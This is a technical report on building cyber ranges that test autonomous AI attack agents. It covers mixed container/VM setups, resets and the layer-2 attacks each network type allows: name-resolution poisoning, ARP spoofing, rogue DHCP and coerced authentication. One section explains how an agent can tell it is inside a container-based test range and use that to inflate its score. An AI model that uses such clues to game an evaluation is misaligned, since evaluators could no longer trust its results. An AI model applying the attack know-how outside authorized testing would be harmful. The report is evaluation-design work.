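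The 70-second difference is a poor estimate of how much startup time a Windows machine would add. The virtual machine ran Linux for ARM processors on an Intel computer, so QEMU had to translate its instructions in software. The timer also stopped when Kubernetes reported the pods ready, which can happen before a guest has finished booting. A Windows machine would avoid the translation but has a much larger system to start. It would also need about half of the 8 GB of memory in one of De Salle's Intel computers.

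To test isolation, De Salle started two copies of the exercise, created a directory in one and checked that it didn't appear in the other. This shows only that the copies had separate file systems. De Salle acknowledges that a student could deliberately interfere with another student's copy over the network, and suggests giving each student a private network. Evaluators of AI agents need network separation even more, because an agent that scans every address it can reach could enter another trial by accident.

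De Salle also had to tell students each machine's address and port. The machines shared the cluster's addresses, so a network scan would not have shown a realistic company network. An agent tested on this range would therefore skip the discovery stage, where the agents in AgentCyberRange spent much of their effort. Giving every host its own address on a bridged network would restore this stage.

### What benchmarks for AI agents mix so far

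Recent benchmarks for AI agents combine containers with Windows virtual machines, but usually the agent runs in the container. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), the agent's container can reach only the model provider and a fixed set of tools. The agent uses these tools to copy files to a Windows machine, run a test program there and restore the machine after a crash. Each test campaign uses disposable copies of one Windows image. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes tests in which agents operate a Windows 11 machine that runs in QEMU inside a container.

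Both benchmarks test individual computers rather than company networks. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, Dos Santos (2026) had agents attack a whole Windows network, A Game of Active Directory, but all five of its hosts are virtual machines. None of these tests requires an agent to break into a containerized service and continue into a real Windows domain. The parts of a mixed range have therefore each worked with AI agents, but there is little evidence about how well they work together.

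### Names and domain membership

A Windows computer finds its domain controller by looking it up in DNS, the system that translates names into addresses. The domain controller usually runs the company's DNS server too. Docker and Kubernetes normally give containers a different DNS server, which has entries for the other containers but not for the Windows domain. The builder has to configure the containers to use the domain controller's DNS server, or forward lookups for the company's domain to it. The Windows machines also need DNS entries for the containers, which should have fixed addresses because a restarted container often gets a new one.

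A domain controller registers the address of its own network card in DNS. In KubeVirt's masquerade mode, that is a private address hidden behind the pod, so workstations that look up the domain controller would get an address they can't reach. A bridged network with a fixed address for the domain controller avoids the problem.

In the example range, the file server should also join the domain so that staff can log in with their usual accounts. Replacing its container deletes the password that the file server shares with the domain controller, unless that password is stored on a separate volume. The new container must also keep the old one's name, but Docker gives each container a new random name by default. The web server and database can stay outside the domain, as many companies' Linux servers do.

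### Clocks

Kerberos's five-minute limit on clock differences also applies between the containers and the Windows virtual machines. Containers use the clock of the kernel they share, while each Windows virtual machine keeps its own clock and first sets it from an emulated hardware clock. QEMU normally sets the hardware clock to universal time, but Windows reads it as local time, so a domain controller configured for New York could start several hours off. The builder can change QEMU's setting or have the domain controller take its time from the machine that hosts the containers.

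An evaluator may want to set the range to a past date, perhaps to match an old Windows snapshot. Containers on the same kernel share a clock, so changing the date for one changes it for all of them. In a dedicated Linux virtual machine, this affects only one copy of the range, but on a Kubernetes server it would affect every trial running there.

### Samba as the file server

Samba implements the Windows file-sharing protocol on Linux. After joining the domain, it can accept domain logins, share folders and enforce permissions on them. An agent with a stolen password can therefore search the file server for documents and more passwords, much as it would on Windows. Liu and colleagues include an attack through shared folders in one of their ranges, which uses only containers.

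A Samba server stops resembling a Windows file server when the agent tries to take over the machine. A common technique on Windows is to copy a program to a shared folder and have Windows run it as a service. Samba can accept the file but can't run it as a Windows service. A domain administrator also normally has full control of a Windows file server, but may control only the shared folders on a Samba server.

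A Samba container is enough if the file server only has to hold a useful document or password during the attack. The file server should be a Windows virtual machine if the attack requires the agent to run programs on it or steal credentials from its memory.

### Monitoring and simulated staff

Palmer and Chen could install the same monitoring agent on every host because their range contained only virtual machines. In a mixed range, each Windows machine can have its own copy, but the containers usually share one on the machine that runs them. Ghanem objected that this mixes the containers' events together.

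This setup also hides the monitoring software from the attacker. On a company's Linux server, an intruder with root can find that software and try to stop it. An agent with root in a container normally can't see or stop a program running outside the container, so a trial could make the defenders look more robust than they would be in the company. If the builder monitors only the Kubernetes servers, the defenders will see too little of the Windows machines, because each Windows virtual machine looks like a single QEMU process from there. Recording what the attacker does in Windows requires monitoring software that runs inside it.

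The workstations also need simulated staff. Crate's operators create them by running commands and operating programs in the accounts of logged-in users, according to *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. In a mixed range, the same method could make a simulated employee on Workstation 1 open documents on the Samba server every few minutes. The workstation would then have credentials in memory for an agent to steal, and the network would carry ordinary traffic between the Windows machines and the containerized services.

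### Resetting both halves together

A builder resets a container by deleting it and starting another from the same image, but has to restore a Windows machine from a saved disk or snapshot. The restored machine's records must still match the data in the containers. Suppose the builder saves the domain controller on Monday and joins the file server to the domain on Tuesday. Restoring Monday's saved copy removes the file server's account from the domain controller, and every domain login to the shared folders fails.

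KubeVirt's *Snapshot Restore API* describes snapshots that each save one virtual machine's disks but not its memory. If the machine is running, a helper program inside it can pause disk writes while KubeVirt takes the snapshot. Without that program, the saved disks are in the state a power cut would leave. The machine must be off for a restore.

For the example range, the builder could save a consistent state in this order:

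1. Join every member to the domain and run the complete attack once to check that it works.
2. Restore a clean copy of the range, then shut down the workstations, the file server and finally the domain controller.
3. Take a snapshot of each Windows machine and copy the containers' data volumes.
4. At each reset, restore all of these together. Start the domain controller first, then the file server and the workstations.
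5. Log in to a shared folder from a workstation before releasing the agent.

The clean copy in step 2 can come from an earlier set of snapshots, taken after the machines joined the domain but before the test attack.

Restoring memory as well is faster because Windows doesn't have to boot. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* reports using QEMU to restore the complete state of its Windows 11 machine in about 30 seconds. Like restored microVMs, the workstations would then need their clocks corrected, and they would have to reconnect to the file server.

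A network with more than one domain controller has a further problem. Controllers in the same domain number their changes and copy them to each other, and each stores the highest number it has received from each of the others. If the builder restores only one controller, that controller reuses numbers the others have already received, so they do not copy its new changes. A password changed on the restored controller might then never reach the rest of the domain.

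Since Windows Server 2012, a domain controller can detect that it was restored from a snapshot by checking the Virtual Machine Generation ID, a number Linux also uses to know when to refresh its random generator. When the number changes, the controller takes a new identity for copying changes, and the other controllers accept its changes again. QEMU can supply this number, but the builder has to configure it. The example range has only one domain controller, so no other controller can reject its changes. That could happen in A Game of Active Directory, which dos Santos describes as having three domains in two forests, or groups of linked domains. At least two of the domains must share a forest, so their controllers exchange some data. The safest approach is to restore all the controllers from snapshots taken while they were off.

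A mixed range is easiest to reset when all its containers run inside one Linux virtual machine. Every part of the range is then inside a virtual machine, so the builder can save the containers, their data and the Windows machines with the same tool.

### How an agent can spot the containers

An agent that breaks into a container can usually recognise it within a few commands. Docker leaves a .dockerenv file at the top of the file system, and the first process is often the web server instead of the program that normally starts Linux. A Kubernetes pod usually contains the address of the cluster's control interface and a token for using it. The builder should remove the token, since it could also give the agent an unplanned attack path.

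The agent can learn more by comparing hosts. Linux creates a random identifier each time it boots, and any user can normally read it. If the web server and the database show the same identifier, they share a kernel. They also usually report the same total memory and uptime.

The agent can see some clues before it breaks in. Hardware addresses on its own network segment may begin with prefixes typical of QEMU or older versions of Docker. A container often has a single open port, while a company server usually offers remote login as well.

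In a range made only of containers, these clues reveal little about which hosts matter. Liu and colleagues even mention Docker in their instructions to the agent. In a mixed range, the builder has given virtual machines to the hosts that matter most to the attack, so an agent may be able to use the clues to find its targets. If someone rebuilt AgentCyberRange with virtual machines for the 43 hosts on the attack paths and containers for the rest, an agent that noticed the difference could ignore 72% of the network. It would then score higher without better judgement, because it would no longer waste steps on those hosts.

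The distinction between Windows and Linux is less of a problem, because attackers in a real company also look for the domain controller, and its open ports identify it anyway. A difference between two Linux servers that should look alike is the misleading clue. A builder can weaken this clue by running some decoys as virtual machines and placing some useful passwords in containers. Fixed host names, ordinary hardware addresses and a remote-login service on every container would also help. Evaluators can then search the trial records for commands that check for containers and see whether the agent changed its targets afterwards.

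### The example range as a mixed range

For the example network, the design with one Linux virtual machine is probably the best choice. The three Windows hosts are full virtual machines, and the Linux machine runs everything else, including the router, as containers.

| Host | Runs as | What matches a real company | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Container | Known weaknesses in the web application | Shared kernel; some background services may be missing |
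| Database | Container | Stored passwords and weak settings | Shared kernel; root has limited powers |
| File server | Samba container in the domain | Shared folders and domain logins | No Windows services or Windows credentials in memory |
| Domain controller | Full virtual machine | Active Directory, Kerberos and Windows security logs | Few accounts and little history |
| Workstation 1 | Full virtual machine | Credentials in memory and endpoint monitoring | Staff are simulated; Credential Guard may be off |
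| Workstation 2 | Full virtual machine | Same as Workstation 1 | Same as Workstation 1 |
| Monitoring sensor | Container | The same inspection software that a company uses | It sees only the traffic that the virtual switch copies to it |

If the planned attack includes a kernel exploit on the web server, that server should run in a virtual machine or a microVM. If it ran in a container that shared a kernel with the router and the sensor, the exploit would give the agent control of those as well.

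Running the Linux services in containers saves little money at this size. In the earlier cloud budget, the five Linux machines, including the router, needed 11 GB of memory. One Linux virtual machine with 8 GB could probably run the same software in containers, which would lower the range's total memory from 26 GB to 23 GB. The range would still need the same Amazon instance, an m8i.2xlarge.

The saving grows with the number of decoys. At the rates Chouliaras and colleagues measured, 30 more small hosts would need about 19 GB as virtual machines and 0.3 GB as containers. A range with only virtual machines would then need an instance twice as large, while the mixed range would still fit in the original one.

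## Where broadcast and other layer-2 traffic works and where it fails

Suppose an agent has taken over the file server in the example range, and an employee on Workstation 1 mistypes that server's name. The network between the two machines mostly determines whether the agent receives the workstation's query, and the kind of machines they are matters very little. A Samba container on a Linux bridge receives the query, but a complete Windows file server on Amazon's own network doesn't, although it is more realistic.

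### Attacks that need a shared segment

When DNS has no entry for a name, Windows can fall back on three protocols that need no server and are vulnerable to name-resolution poisoning. LLMNR (Link-Local Multicast Name Resolution) and mDNS (multicast DNS) send the query to a multicast group, while the older NBT-NS (NetBIOS Name Service) broadcasts it.

ARP spoofing works only if a false ARP reply reaches the victim. OpenStack's *ARP spoofing filtering via ebtables* describes the usual form, in which the attacker announces, without waiting for a request, that someone else's IP address belongs to its own network card.

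An attacker can also hand out false network settings. A computer that joins a network normally broadcasts a request for an IP address, and a DHCP server replies with the address, the router and the DNS server. An attacker on the same segment can reply first. Windows also requests IPv6 settings by default, even on IPv4-only networks, and it prefers IPv6 when it has both. An attacker who answers that request can become the workstation's DNS server without having to reply before the company's DHCP server.

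Passive listening is the quietest of these attacks. The broadcasts and multicasts that an attacker receives anyway reveal many machine names and addresses. According to Ca' Foscari University of Venice's *Network switches and hubs*, a switch also sends a frame to every host when it hasn't yet learned where the destination is, so an attacker occasionally sees a frame meant for another host.

The host does matter for ARP spoofing, because forging ARP replies requires permission to send raw frames. Root has this permission on a virtual machine, but root in a container needs the NET_RAW privilege. Docker grants it by default, and Aqua Security's *Possible Arp Spoof* notes that Kubernetes clusters commonly do too. A builder who removes NET_RAW as a precaution also disables ARP spoofing in the range. Name-resolution poisoning can still work, because it needs only ordinary network access.

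A flaw in Docker is a good reason to consider removing NET_RAW. Red Hat's *CVE-2020-13401* describes how the bridges Docker created accepted IPv6 router advertisements, the messages a router sends to announce itself. A container with NET_RAW could send false advertisements and intercept traffic from another container or from the host's network. On an unpatched server, an agent could use this to attack the machine running the range as well as the range itself.

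### Someone has to ask

Poisoning requires a host that sends a query, so A Game of Active Directory (GOAD), the practice network that Happe and Cito used, includes two scripted users. One tries to connect to a file share every three minutes and the other every five. The first script misspells the server's name by one letter, so Windows sends a query for that name to the whole segment.

One of the two users has a weak password, which an attacker can guess offline from the captured login. The other has a strong password but is a domain administrator, so the attacker gains more by relaying the login to another server that accepts it.

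In a two-hour trial, these scripts give an agent about 40 chances with one user and 24 with the other. That regularity makes the attack easier than waiting for one employee to make a typing error, but a large office has many more sources of such queries, including old shortcuts to servers that no longer exist and programs that search for a web proxy. breakingbad's *ID06* documents another Windows lab, which has a command that makes a chosen host send the query. An evaluator could use such a command to send a single query at a random time, which would test whether the agent keeps listening.

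### Tracing one name query

Workstation 1, at 10.0.2.21, broadcasts an NBT-NS query for the misspelled name. The frame carries the "everyone" hardware address and the IP address 10.0.2.255, the office subnet's broadcast address. The agent is on the file server, at 10.0.2.10. If the agent receives the query, it can send a false reply as an ordinary packet to the workstation, which any of the networks below would deliver.

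On a Linux bridge, which Proxmox uses by default, the hypervisor writes the frame to a TAP device, a virtual network interface on the host that a program operates in place of a physical card. The bridge copies the frame to every other port on the subnet, so the file server receives it whether the server is a container, a microVM or a full virtual machine. The LLMNR and mDNS versions of the query also arrive, because those protocols use a multicast address range that Linux bridges forward to every port.

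**Docker's default network** is also a Linux bridge. According to Docker's *Bridge network driver*, containers on the same bridge can reach one another without restriction, while Docker blocks access from other networks. A virtual machine can join the bridge too. jvns.ca's *Day 41* (2021) describes attaching a Firecracker microVM's TAP device to it, and a builder can do the same with a Windows machine on QEMU. The builder then has to reserve the machine's address, because Docker doesn't track it and may assign it to a container. If the workstation is on a different bridge, the server routes packets between the two networks but doesn't forward the query.

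Tenable's *CIS Docker 1.12.0 v1.0.0 L2.audit*, a security checklist for an old version of Docker, warns that the default bridge is open to ARP spoofing because nothing filters its traffic. It recommends creating separate networks. Those are normally Linux bridges too, so this protects containers from other networks but not from containers on the same network. This suits range builders, who can give each subnet its own Docker network and still run the attacks inside it.

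Kubernetes leaves networking to a plugin, and plugins differ in how they handle layer-2 traffic. Calico, a widely used plugin from Tigera, routes all traffic. Tigera's *Frequently asked questions* explains that each pod has its own address but no subnet or broadcast domain. If the workstation is a KubeVirt virtual machine on such a network, its query stops at its host and doesn't reach the file server's pod, even if that pod runs on the same host. Calico can also give a pod an address ending in .255, which an ordinary office subnet would reserve for broadcasts.

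False ARP replies don't help the agent on Calico either. The pod sends all its traffic to one gateway address, 169.254.1.1, and the server answers the ARP request for that address. Simpler plugins connect the pods on each server with a bridge, and Aqua Security's warning about ARP spoofing applies to those plugins. With them, an agent could attack pods on its own server this way but not pods on another, so the result could depend on where Kubernetes happened to place each host.

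If the builder uses Multus to connect both the workstation and the file server to a second, bridged network, the query crosses that bridge. When the workstation and file server run on different servers, the network between those servers has to carry the frame. In *GKE Multi-network (Multus + ipvlan L2 + Whereabouts)*, a user of Google's Kubernetes service describes adding a second interface that was supposed to provide layer-2 connectivity. The pod's ARP request reached the server's network card, but no reply came back from Google's network.

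Whether broadcast works between Firecracker microVMs depends on how the builder sets up the network. Each microVM communicates with the host through a TAP device, as Majkowski explains in *Virtual networking 101*. Firecracker's network guide starts with a routed setup, in which each microVM has its own subnet of four addresses, one for the microVM, one for the host's end of the TAP device, and two reserved. In this setup, the file server and the workstation are on different subnets, so a broadcast query from one never reaches the other. The agent may also notice that its subnet has room for only one other machine.

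The guide's alternative is to attach the TAP devices to a bridge, which lets the query arrive. The guide warns that this exposes the microVM to the local network. It does if the bridge includes the server's physical network card, but a range doesn't need that card on the bridge. A bridge that connects only the range's hosts carries the same broadcasts without giving the agent a route out of the range.

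MicroVMs are especially easy to isolate by mistake when evaluators restore many copies of a snapshot. For clones running at the same time, the guide recommends placing each microVM behind address translation in its own network namespace, a separate set of network interfaces and rules on the host. If a builder does this for every microVM in a range, each one ends up alone on its segment. Builders can avoid this by using one namespace per copy of the range, with a bridge inside it for each subnet. All 50 copies can then use the same addresses without conflict, and broadcasts still work within each copy.

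Kata's link between the pod and its guest doesn't block the query. Kata Containers' *Networking* explains that a filter on the host redirects everything arriving at the pod's network interface to the guest's TAP device, and does the reverse for outgoing traffic. The guest therefore receives whatever the pod would have received, so the query reaches it with a bridged plugin but not with Calico.

Kata also supports an older method, MACVTAP, which attaches the guest directly to an existing interface. According to Ganeti's *MacVTap support*, a guest connected this way can't change its hardware address, and the chosen mode determines how guests can communicate. A builder should therefore test MACVTAP before relying on it for layer-2 attacks.

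### The native networks of Amazon, Azure and Google

Suppose instead that Workstation 1 and the file server are separate rented machines on the same cloud subnet. All three providers discard the workstation's broadcast, even though the network looks like an ordinary office segment from inside, with addresses such as 10.0.2.21 and a router at the start of the range.

The reason is easiest to see on AWS. A reader's comment on *Figuring Out AWS Networking* (2018) quotes the explanation in Amazon's study guide for network engineers. When one instance sends an ARP request for another, the hypervisor on its physical server intercepts the request, looks up the address in a mapping service, and writes the ARP reply itself. The mapping service records every instance in the customer's network and the physical server each one runs on. The hypervisors then wrap the instances' packets and send them directly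 between the physical servers. Before delivering a packet, the receiving side checks that the sender is where the packet indicates.

This process doesn't need broadcast frames, and Amazon provides no way to send them. The agent's false ARP replies also fail, because Amazon decides where packets go from its own records, which the agent can't change by making an announcement on the segment. Another reader replied to the same post that ARP works even though layer 2 doesn't.

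ARP replies differ among the providers. *AWS Networking 101* reports that an instance on Amazon that sends an ARP request for another instance receives that instance's real hardware address, and that Amazon uses this address to deliver packets within a subnet. On Azure, according to *Azure Networking 101*, every host on the subnet appears to have the same hardware address, which belongs to Azure's virtual router. Azure delivers packets by IP address alone. Microsoft describes its virtual networks as layer-3 overlays and states that Azure "does not support any Layer 2 semantics."

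On Google Cloud, a machine's ARP behaviour depends on its operating system. Google Cloud's *Compute instance netmasks* explains that Linux machines normally have a network mask that covers only their own address, so they send everything to the gateway and never look for neighbours. Windows machines have the mask of the whole subnet and send ARP requests to find neighbours. Google intercepts these requests and replies with a hardware address even if no machine is using the requested IP address.

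These differences can mislead an agent before it attacks anything. Many attackers use ARP requests to find hosts, since even a machine that blocks all other traffic normally has to answer them. From a Windows machine on Google Cloud, an ARP scan could make an almost empty subnet look full. On Azure, identical hardware addresses could make the hosts look like one computer. An agent that switched to an ordinary port scan would get an accurate picture on all three clouds. ARP scanning there therefore tests whether an agent recovers from a confusing result, but no office network would produce that result.

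The monitoring sensor, like the agent, can't see some network traffic. AWS can copy an instance's traffic to a sensor, but *Traffic Mirroring limitations* says it can't copy ARP or DHCP. An evaluator therefore can't test whether a defender would notice ARP spoofing or a rogue DHCP server. Passive listeners don't receive stray frames either. An answer on AWS's support forum, *unknown unicast traffic forwarding support within a subnet*, says that AWS generally doesn't support sending frames with unknown destinations to every host.

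The table shows the trace result for each network, assuming that the agent has root on the file server and may send raw frames.

| Network between the two hosts | Does the name query arrive? | What happens to ARP |
|---|---|---|
| Linux bridge | Yes | Requests reach every host; false replies work |
| Docker's default network, both hosts attached | Yes | Same as a Linux bridge |
| Kubernetes with Calico | No | The server answers for the gateway; false replies fail |
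| Second Kubernetes network with a bridge | Yes, on the same server | Same as a Linux bridge |
| Firecracker, routed TAP | No | Only the host receives requests; false replies fail |
| Firecracker, bridged TAP | Yes | Same as a Linux bridge |
| Kata | Same as the pod's network | Same as the pod's network |
| Amazon | No | Amazon replies with the real hardware address; false replies fail |
| Azure | No | All hosts show the router's hardware address; false replies fail |
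| Google Cloud | No | Google replies even for unused addresses; false replies fail |

Not every cloud works like these three. IBM's *Configuring the ARP broadcast in Power Virtual Server subnets* describes a setting that makes ARP requests reach the whole subnet. The setting covers ARP, so a builder would still have to check whether name queries get through. The service's machines use IBM's Power processors, which don't run Windows.

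Some virtual networks pass certain kinds of layer-2 traffic and block others. OpenStack private clouds deliver broadcasts between virtual machines on a subnet, but they normally filter out ARP replies that a machine sends for addresses it doesn't own. In an OpenStack range with default settings, name-resolution poisoning would work but ARP spoofing wouldn't.

### Coerced authentication as a substitute

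Orange Cyberdefense's *Aws*, the guide to installing GOAD on Amazon's cloud, states that LLMNR, NBT-NS and other poisoning attacks will not work there and that only "coerce" attacks will. The scripted users still send their queries, but no other host receives them.

In coerced authentication, the attacker makes a Windows machine try to log in to an address the attacker chooses. Several Windows services let one computer ask another to connect back to it, for example to send updates about a print job. The attacker sends such a request to the domain controller and names its own machine as the destination. The domain controller connects and tries to log in, and the attacker relays that login to another server. Both the request and the login are ordinary packets between two IP addresses, so they can cross routers and cloud networks.

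This replaces only part of what poisoning offers. The login usually comes from the computer's own account, whose password is too long and random to guess offline, so the only practical use for the login is to relay it. The attacker also usually needs a valid domain account to make the request, because Microsoft has closed some of the routes that worked without one. Poisoning can provide that first account to an attacker who has no password.

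Coerced authentication and poisoning also require different behaviour from an agent. With coercion, the agent chooses a target and gets a response at once, whereas poisoning suits an agent that starts listening, does other work and returns later. Defenders can also trace coercion to its source more easily, because the agent has to contact the target directly. An evaluator who moves GOAD to Amazon and counts coercion as the equivalent step has therefore changed the order of the attack and the skills being tested.

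An attacker may still find a way in when poisoning fails. In *How to Run NodeZero® vs. GOAD*, Sunkavally (2025) describes setting up GOAD on Amazon for NodeZero, an autonomous attack product sold by his employer, Horizon3. He chose Amazon partly to rule out poisoning, updated all the Windows machines and turned on Microsoft's antivirus software. NodeZero tried poisoning anyway and got nothing. It then found a domain controller that let anyone list its users, and used that list to start its attack. Horizon3 reports that it went on to take over every domain. GOAD has enough other weaknesses to be solved without poisoning, but a range whose only intended path depends on poisoning would be impossible to solve on Amazon.

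### Restoring the missing traffic

The simplest fix is nested virtualization, which keeps traffic between the range's machines off the cloud provider's network. For the example range, the builder needs one bridge for the server subnet and another for the office, with the router connected to both. The workstation's query then stays inside the instance and doesn't reach Amazon's network, which would discard it.

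The builder must not attach these bridges directly to the instance's network card, because the inner guests have hardware addresses that Amazon hasn't assigned. *AWS Networking 101* warns that a machine whose hardware or IP address differs from Amazon's records usually loses its connection. Traffic leaving the range should pass through the outer guest, which replaces the inner address with its own.

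Docker can block traffic on the range's bridges if it runs on the same Linux system. Its firewall rules normally block traffic between networks, and on some systems Linux also applies them to frames crossing other bridges. Two Windows machines on a correctly built bridge may then fail to communicate. Running the containers in their own virtual machine, as in the mixed version of the example range, avoids this.

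A range that doesn't fit in one instance needs an overlay, a virtual network that runs on top of the provider's. VXLAN is the usual choice because it carries whole layer-2 frames inside ordinary UDP packets. Suppose Workstation 1 and the file server are inner guests on different instances:

1. The workstation broadcasts its query, and the bridge on its instance copies the frame to every port, including a VXLAN interface.
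2. The VXLAN interface wraps the frame in a UDP packet and sends one copy to each of the other instances.
3. The provider delivers these packets normally, because each one is addressed to a single machine.
4. The other instances unwrap the frame and pass it to their own bridges, and the file server receives it.

VXLAN can use multicast to distribute the copies in step 2, but most cloud networks don't carry multicast, so the builder has to give each instance a list of the others. A range spread over five instances sends four copies of every broadcast. This load is negligible for a few dozen hosts but can matter in very large networks. IBM found that broadcasts put significant overhead on the kernel when many containers shared one Docker bridge. One remedy it discusses is blocking broadcasts, but that would remove the traffic the builder is trying to support.

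The wrapping also takes up space in each packet. The inner frame has a 14-byte header, VXLAN and UDP add 8 bytes each, and the outer IP header adds 20:

14 + 8 + 8 + 20 = 50 bytes

If the provider's largest packet is 1,500 bytes, the range's hosts can send packets of at most 1,450 bytes. Ubuntu's *Bridge network* lists defaults of 1,500 for an ordinary bridge and 1,450 for one that uses VXLAN. The Google machine in the forum report above had a limit of 1,460 bytes, which would leave 1,410 for the range's hosts.

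A builder who forgets to lower the packet size limit on the hosts may not notice at first, because name queries and logins use small packets and work normally. A large file transfer can stall, however, so an agent could steal a valid password, open the shared folder and then fail to download the document it needs. On Amazon, most instances can exchange packets of up to 9,001 bytes within one network, so the builder can usually leave the hosts' limit at 1,500 bytes.

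Other tunnels are less suitable than VXLAN. Calico can use IP-in-IP, but that carries only IP packets, so it can't reproduce a layer-2 segment. GRE can carry Ethernet frames, but Microsoft blocks both GRE and IP-in-IP on Azure. VXLAN works there because Azure treats it as ordinary UDP.

Docker also offers networks that span several servers and use VXLAN internally, but they don't fix the problem well. Revolve's *Deep dive into Docker Overlay Networks* shows that Docker fills in each container's hardware address in advance and lets the VXLAN interface answer ARP requests from that list. In *Libnetwork Overlay driver and Multicast*, a user of a development version of Docker 1.9 found that multicast worked on one server but didn't reach a second. That version is very old, but a builder should test for the same failure in a current one. Revolve's *Deep dive 3 into Docker Overlay networks* explains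 how to build a VXLAN network by hand, which gives more control. Its example also turns on the option to answer ARP requests by proxy, which a range builder should leave off.

The VXLAN interfaces belong in the outer guests, where the agent can't see or change them. Windows workstations have no simple way to create a VXLAN tunnel, so workstations rented as separate instances are hard to add to the overlay. A network with Windows hosts therefore usually still needs nested virtualization, with VXLAN connecting the nested guests across several instances.

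Amazon and Google sell multicast as a separate service, but it doesn't reproduce an office network segment. AWS describes its gateway as a multicast router between subnets, for hosts that have joined a group. It doesn't carry NBT-NS broadcasts, and LLMNR and mDNS queries use addresses that routers aren't supposed to forward. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Multicast overview*, Google's service also supports only one series of machines. The smallest machine listed there has 32 virtual processors, while a workstation in the example range needs two.

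A short test can confirm that any of these repairs worked. On Workstation 1, the builder looks up a name that doesn't exist while recording traffic on the file server. If the query appears there, the builder can clear the workstation's stored ARP entries, contact another host from it and check that the ARP request also appears. Running this test on every copy of the range would also detect whether Kubernetes has moved one of the hosts to a different server.

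### What a Linux bridge leaves out

A Linux bridge handles ordinary frames as a switch does, but company switches also announce their model and port number to connected devices, and some require a computer to log in before they accept its traffic. These functions use frames with a small set of reserved addresses, which are meant to travel no further than the next device. By default, a Linux bridge doesn't forward most of them. A physical switch doesn't either, but it sends and answers them itself, while a plain Linux bridge mostly ignores them. An agent in a range therefore can't learn about the network from a switch's announcements or attack the switch's own settings to reach another VLAN. To include such attacks, the builder has to run a vendor's switch software in a virtual machine, where it is available, and set the bridge to forward the control frames.

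Many company switches also protect against the attacks in this section. They can accept DHCP replies only from the port where the real server is connected. They can also record which address that server gave to each computer and use the record to reject false ARP replies. Finally, they can limit how many hardware addresses may appear on one port, which stops an attacker from filling the switch's address table to make it send frames to every port.

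A plain Linux bridge has none of these protections switched on, so ARP spoofing is easier than it would be on a well-run office network. *Cross-Container ARP Poisoning* describes this long-standing problem. The security firm NCC reported that one Linux container could intercept another's traffic over a bridge, and Ubuntu's developers closed the report without a fix. NCC suggested using ebtables, Linux's traditional filter for layer-2 frames. A range builder can use it to imitate a company switch, with a rule for each port listing the allowed addresses. An evaluator could then run the same trial with and without the rules to see whether the agent finds another route when spoofing is blocked.

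Wireless networks are a larger omission. On a virtual switch, an agent can't record radio signals, set up a fake access point, or disconnect users and lure them onto it. Linux can simulate wireless cards in software, which allows some of these attacks between Linux hosts, but it doesn't reproduce the signal strengths and distances that often decide whether they work in an office. *Bridged network* also notes that a server needs wired Ethernet to bridge its virtual machines to the local network. This affects a builder who wants to connect a range on a laptop to real office equipment, but not one whose bridge stays inside the laptop.

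### Networks that have no such traffic anyway

The loss of broadcasts matters little for some ranges, because well-defended companies turn off LLMNR and NBT-NS, and many companies have moved their servers to the same clouds that discard broadcasts. If the evaluator wants to reproduce a company whose servers all run on Azure, Azure's own network is the most faithful one available, and adding broadcasts would make the range less faithful. This could well be true of the server subnet in the example range.

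The office subnet is different because the staff's computers are usually on a physical network, even if the servers aren't. That network may be wireless and block traffic between its users, or an employee may work from home over a connection that doesn't carry broadcasts. But many offices have ordinary wired segments where the computers use Windows's default settings. GOAD includes its weaknesses because penetration testers keep finding them, and Sunkavally writes that Horizon3 sees the same kinds of misconfiguration in its clients' networks all the time.

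Hardening can also leave some of these attacks working, whereas all of them fail on Amazon's network, however the machines are configured. An administrator who turns off LLMNR on the workstations may forget NBT-NS or overlook the IPv6 requests that Windows keeps sending. An old machine outside the domain may never receive the new settings. Finding what the administrator missed is a large part of an attacker's skill, and an agent can show it only on a segment that carries the traffic these attacks need.

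A builder using a Linux bridge can imitate a hardened office by turning off the name protocols in Windows's settings and adding filters to the bridge, or an ordinary office by doing neither. A builder using a cloud's native network can imitate only the hardened office. Sunkavally's approach is reasonable for a deliberately harder test, because he states at the start that poisoning is impossible there. An evaluator who publishes a score from such a range should also state this, since a reader who knows only that the range contains a Windows domain will probably assume that poisoning was possible on its office segment.

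## Whether the substrate changes a measured result

An evaluator who publishes a score from one range needs to know whether the score would have been different on another substrate. One view is that agents succeed or fail mainly through reasoning and persistence, so a cheap substrate measures them well enough. The opposing view is that leaving out systems and traffic removes whole attack routes and defences, so the score depends heavily on what the builder omitted. There is some evidence for each view, but no direct test of either.

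### Reasoning or missing routes

The first view draws on studies of why attacks fail. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined 200 failed attempts by five AI agents. They attributed 42% to gaps in tools or knowledge, such as a malformed command after a correct diagnosis. In the other 58%, the agent had what it needed but planned badly, for example by losing track of a password or committing too early to one path.

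Planning mattered more in longer attacks. On 104 web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, better tooling resolved 68% of the failures. On A Game of Active Directory, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of the failures remained after the tooling improved. Deng and colleagues then gave agents a way to estimate how hard each path is, and planning failures fell from 58% to 27%.

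These figures describe only what agents did with the routes available to them. If a range has no broadcasts, an agent may never try name-resolution poisoning, so there will be no failed attempt to reveal the missing route. Comparing models on a single network also can't show how much the network matters. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call model capability the dominant factor because, on the same practice network, Dante, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 flags, Claude Opus 4.5 at most 8 and a small model only 1.

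Planning may also be less of an obstacle for newer agents. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older agent with a newer one on two practice machines. The older agent completed about half of the 14 subtasks on each. The newer one solved both machines in every run that met the study's conditions, typically in 20 to 27 minutes, though the sample is small. An agent that rarely plans badly is limited mainly by which attack routes exist.

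*AutoSUT* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) supports the opposing view. It sorts 691 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, by what each needs from a test network. It classes only 19 (2.7%) as suitable for containers, 76.1% as needing a virtual machine, and 21.1% as needing wider infrastructure such as a Windows domain.

Those percentages depend heavily on how the researchers classified techniques that their explicit rules didn't cover. They assigned these techniques, 67.3% of the total, to virtual machines to be cautious. If all of them could run in containers, the share that containers can't support would fall from 97.2% to 29.9%. The paper incorrectly describes this share as a majority under every assumption. The rules also treat a need for root as a reason to use a virtual machine, although agents in AgentCyberRange became root in containers.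 Still, even the lowest estimate leaves about 200 techniques that a container-only range can't reproduce.

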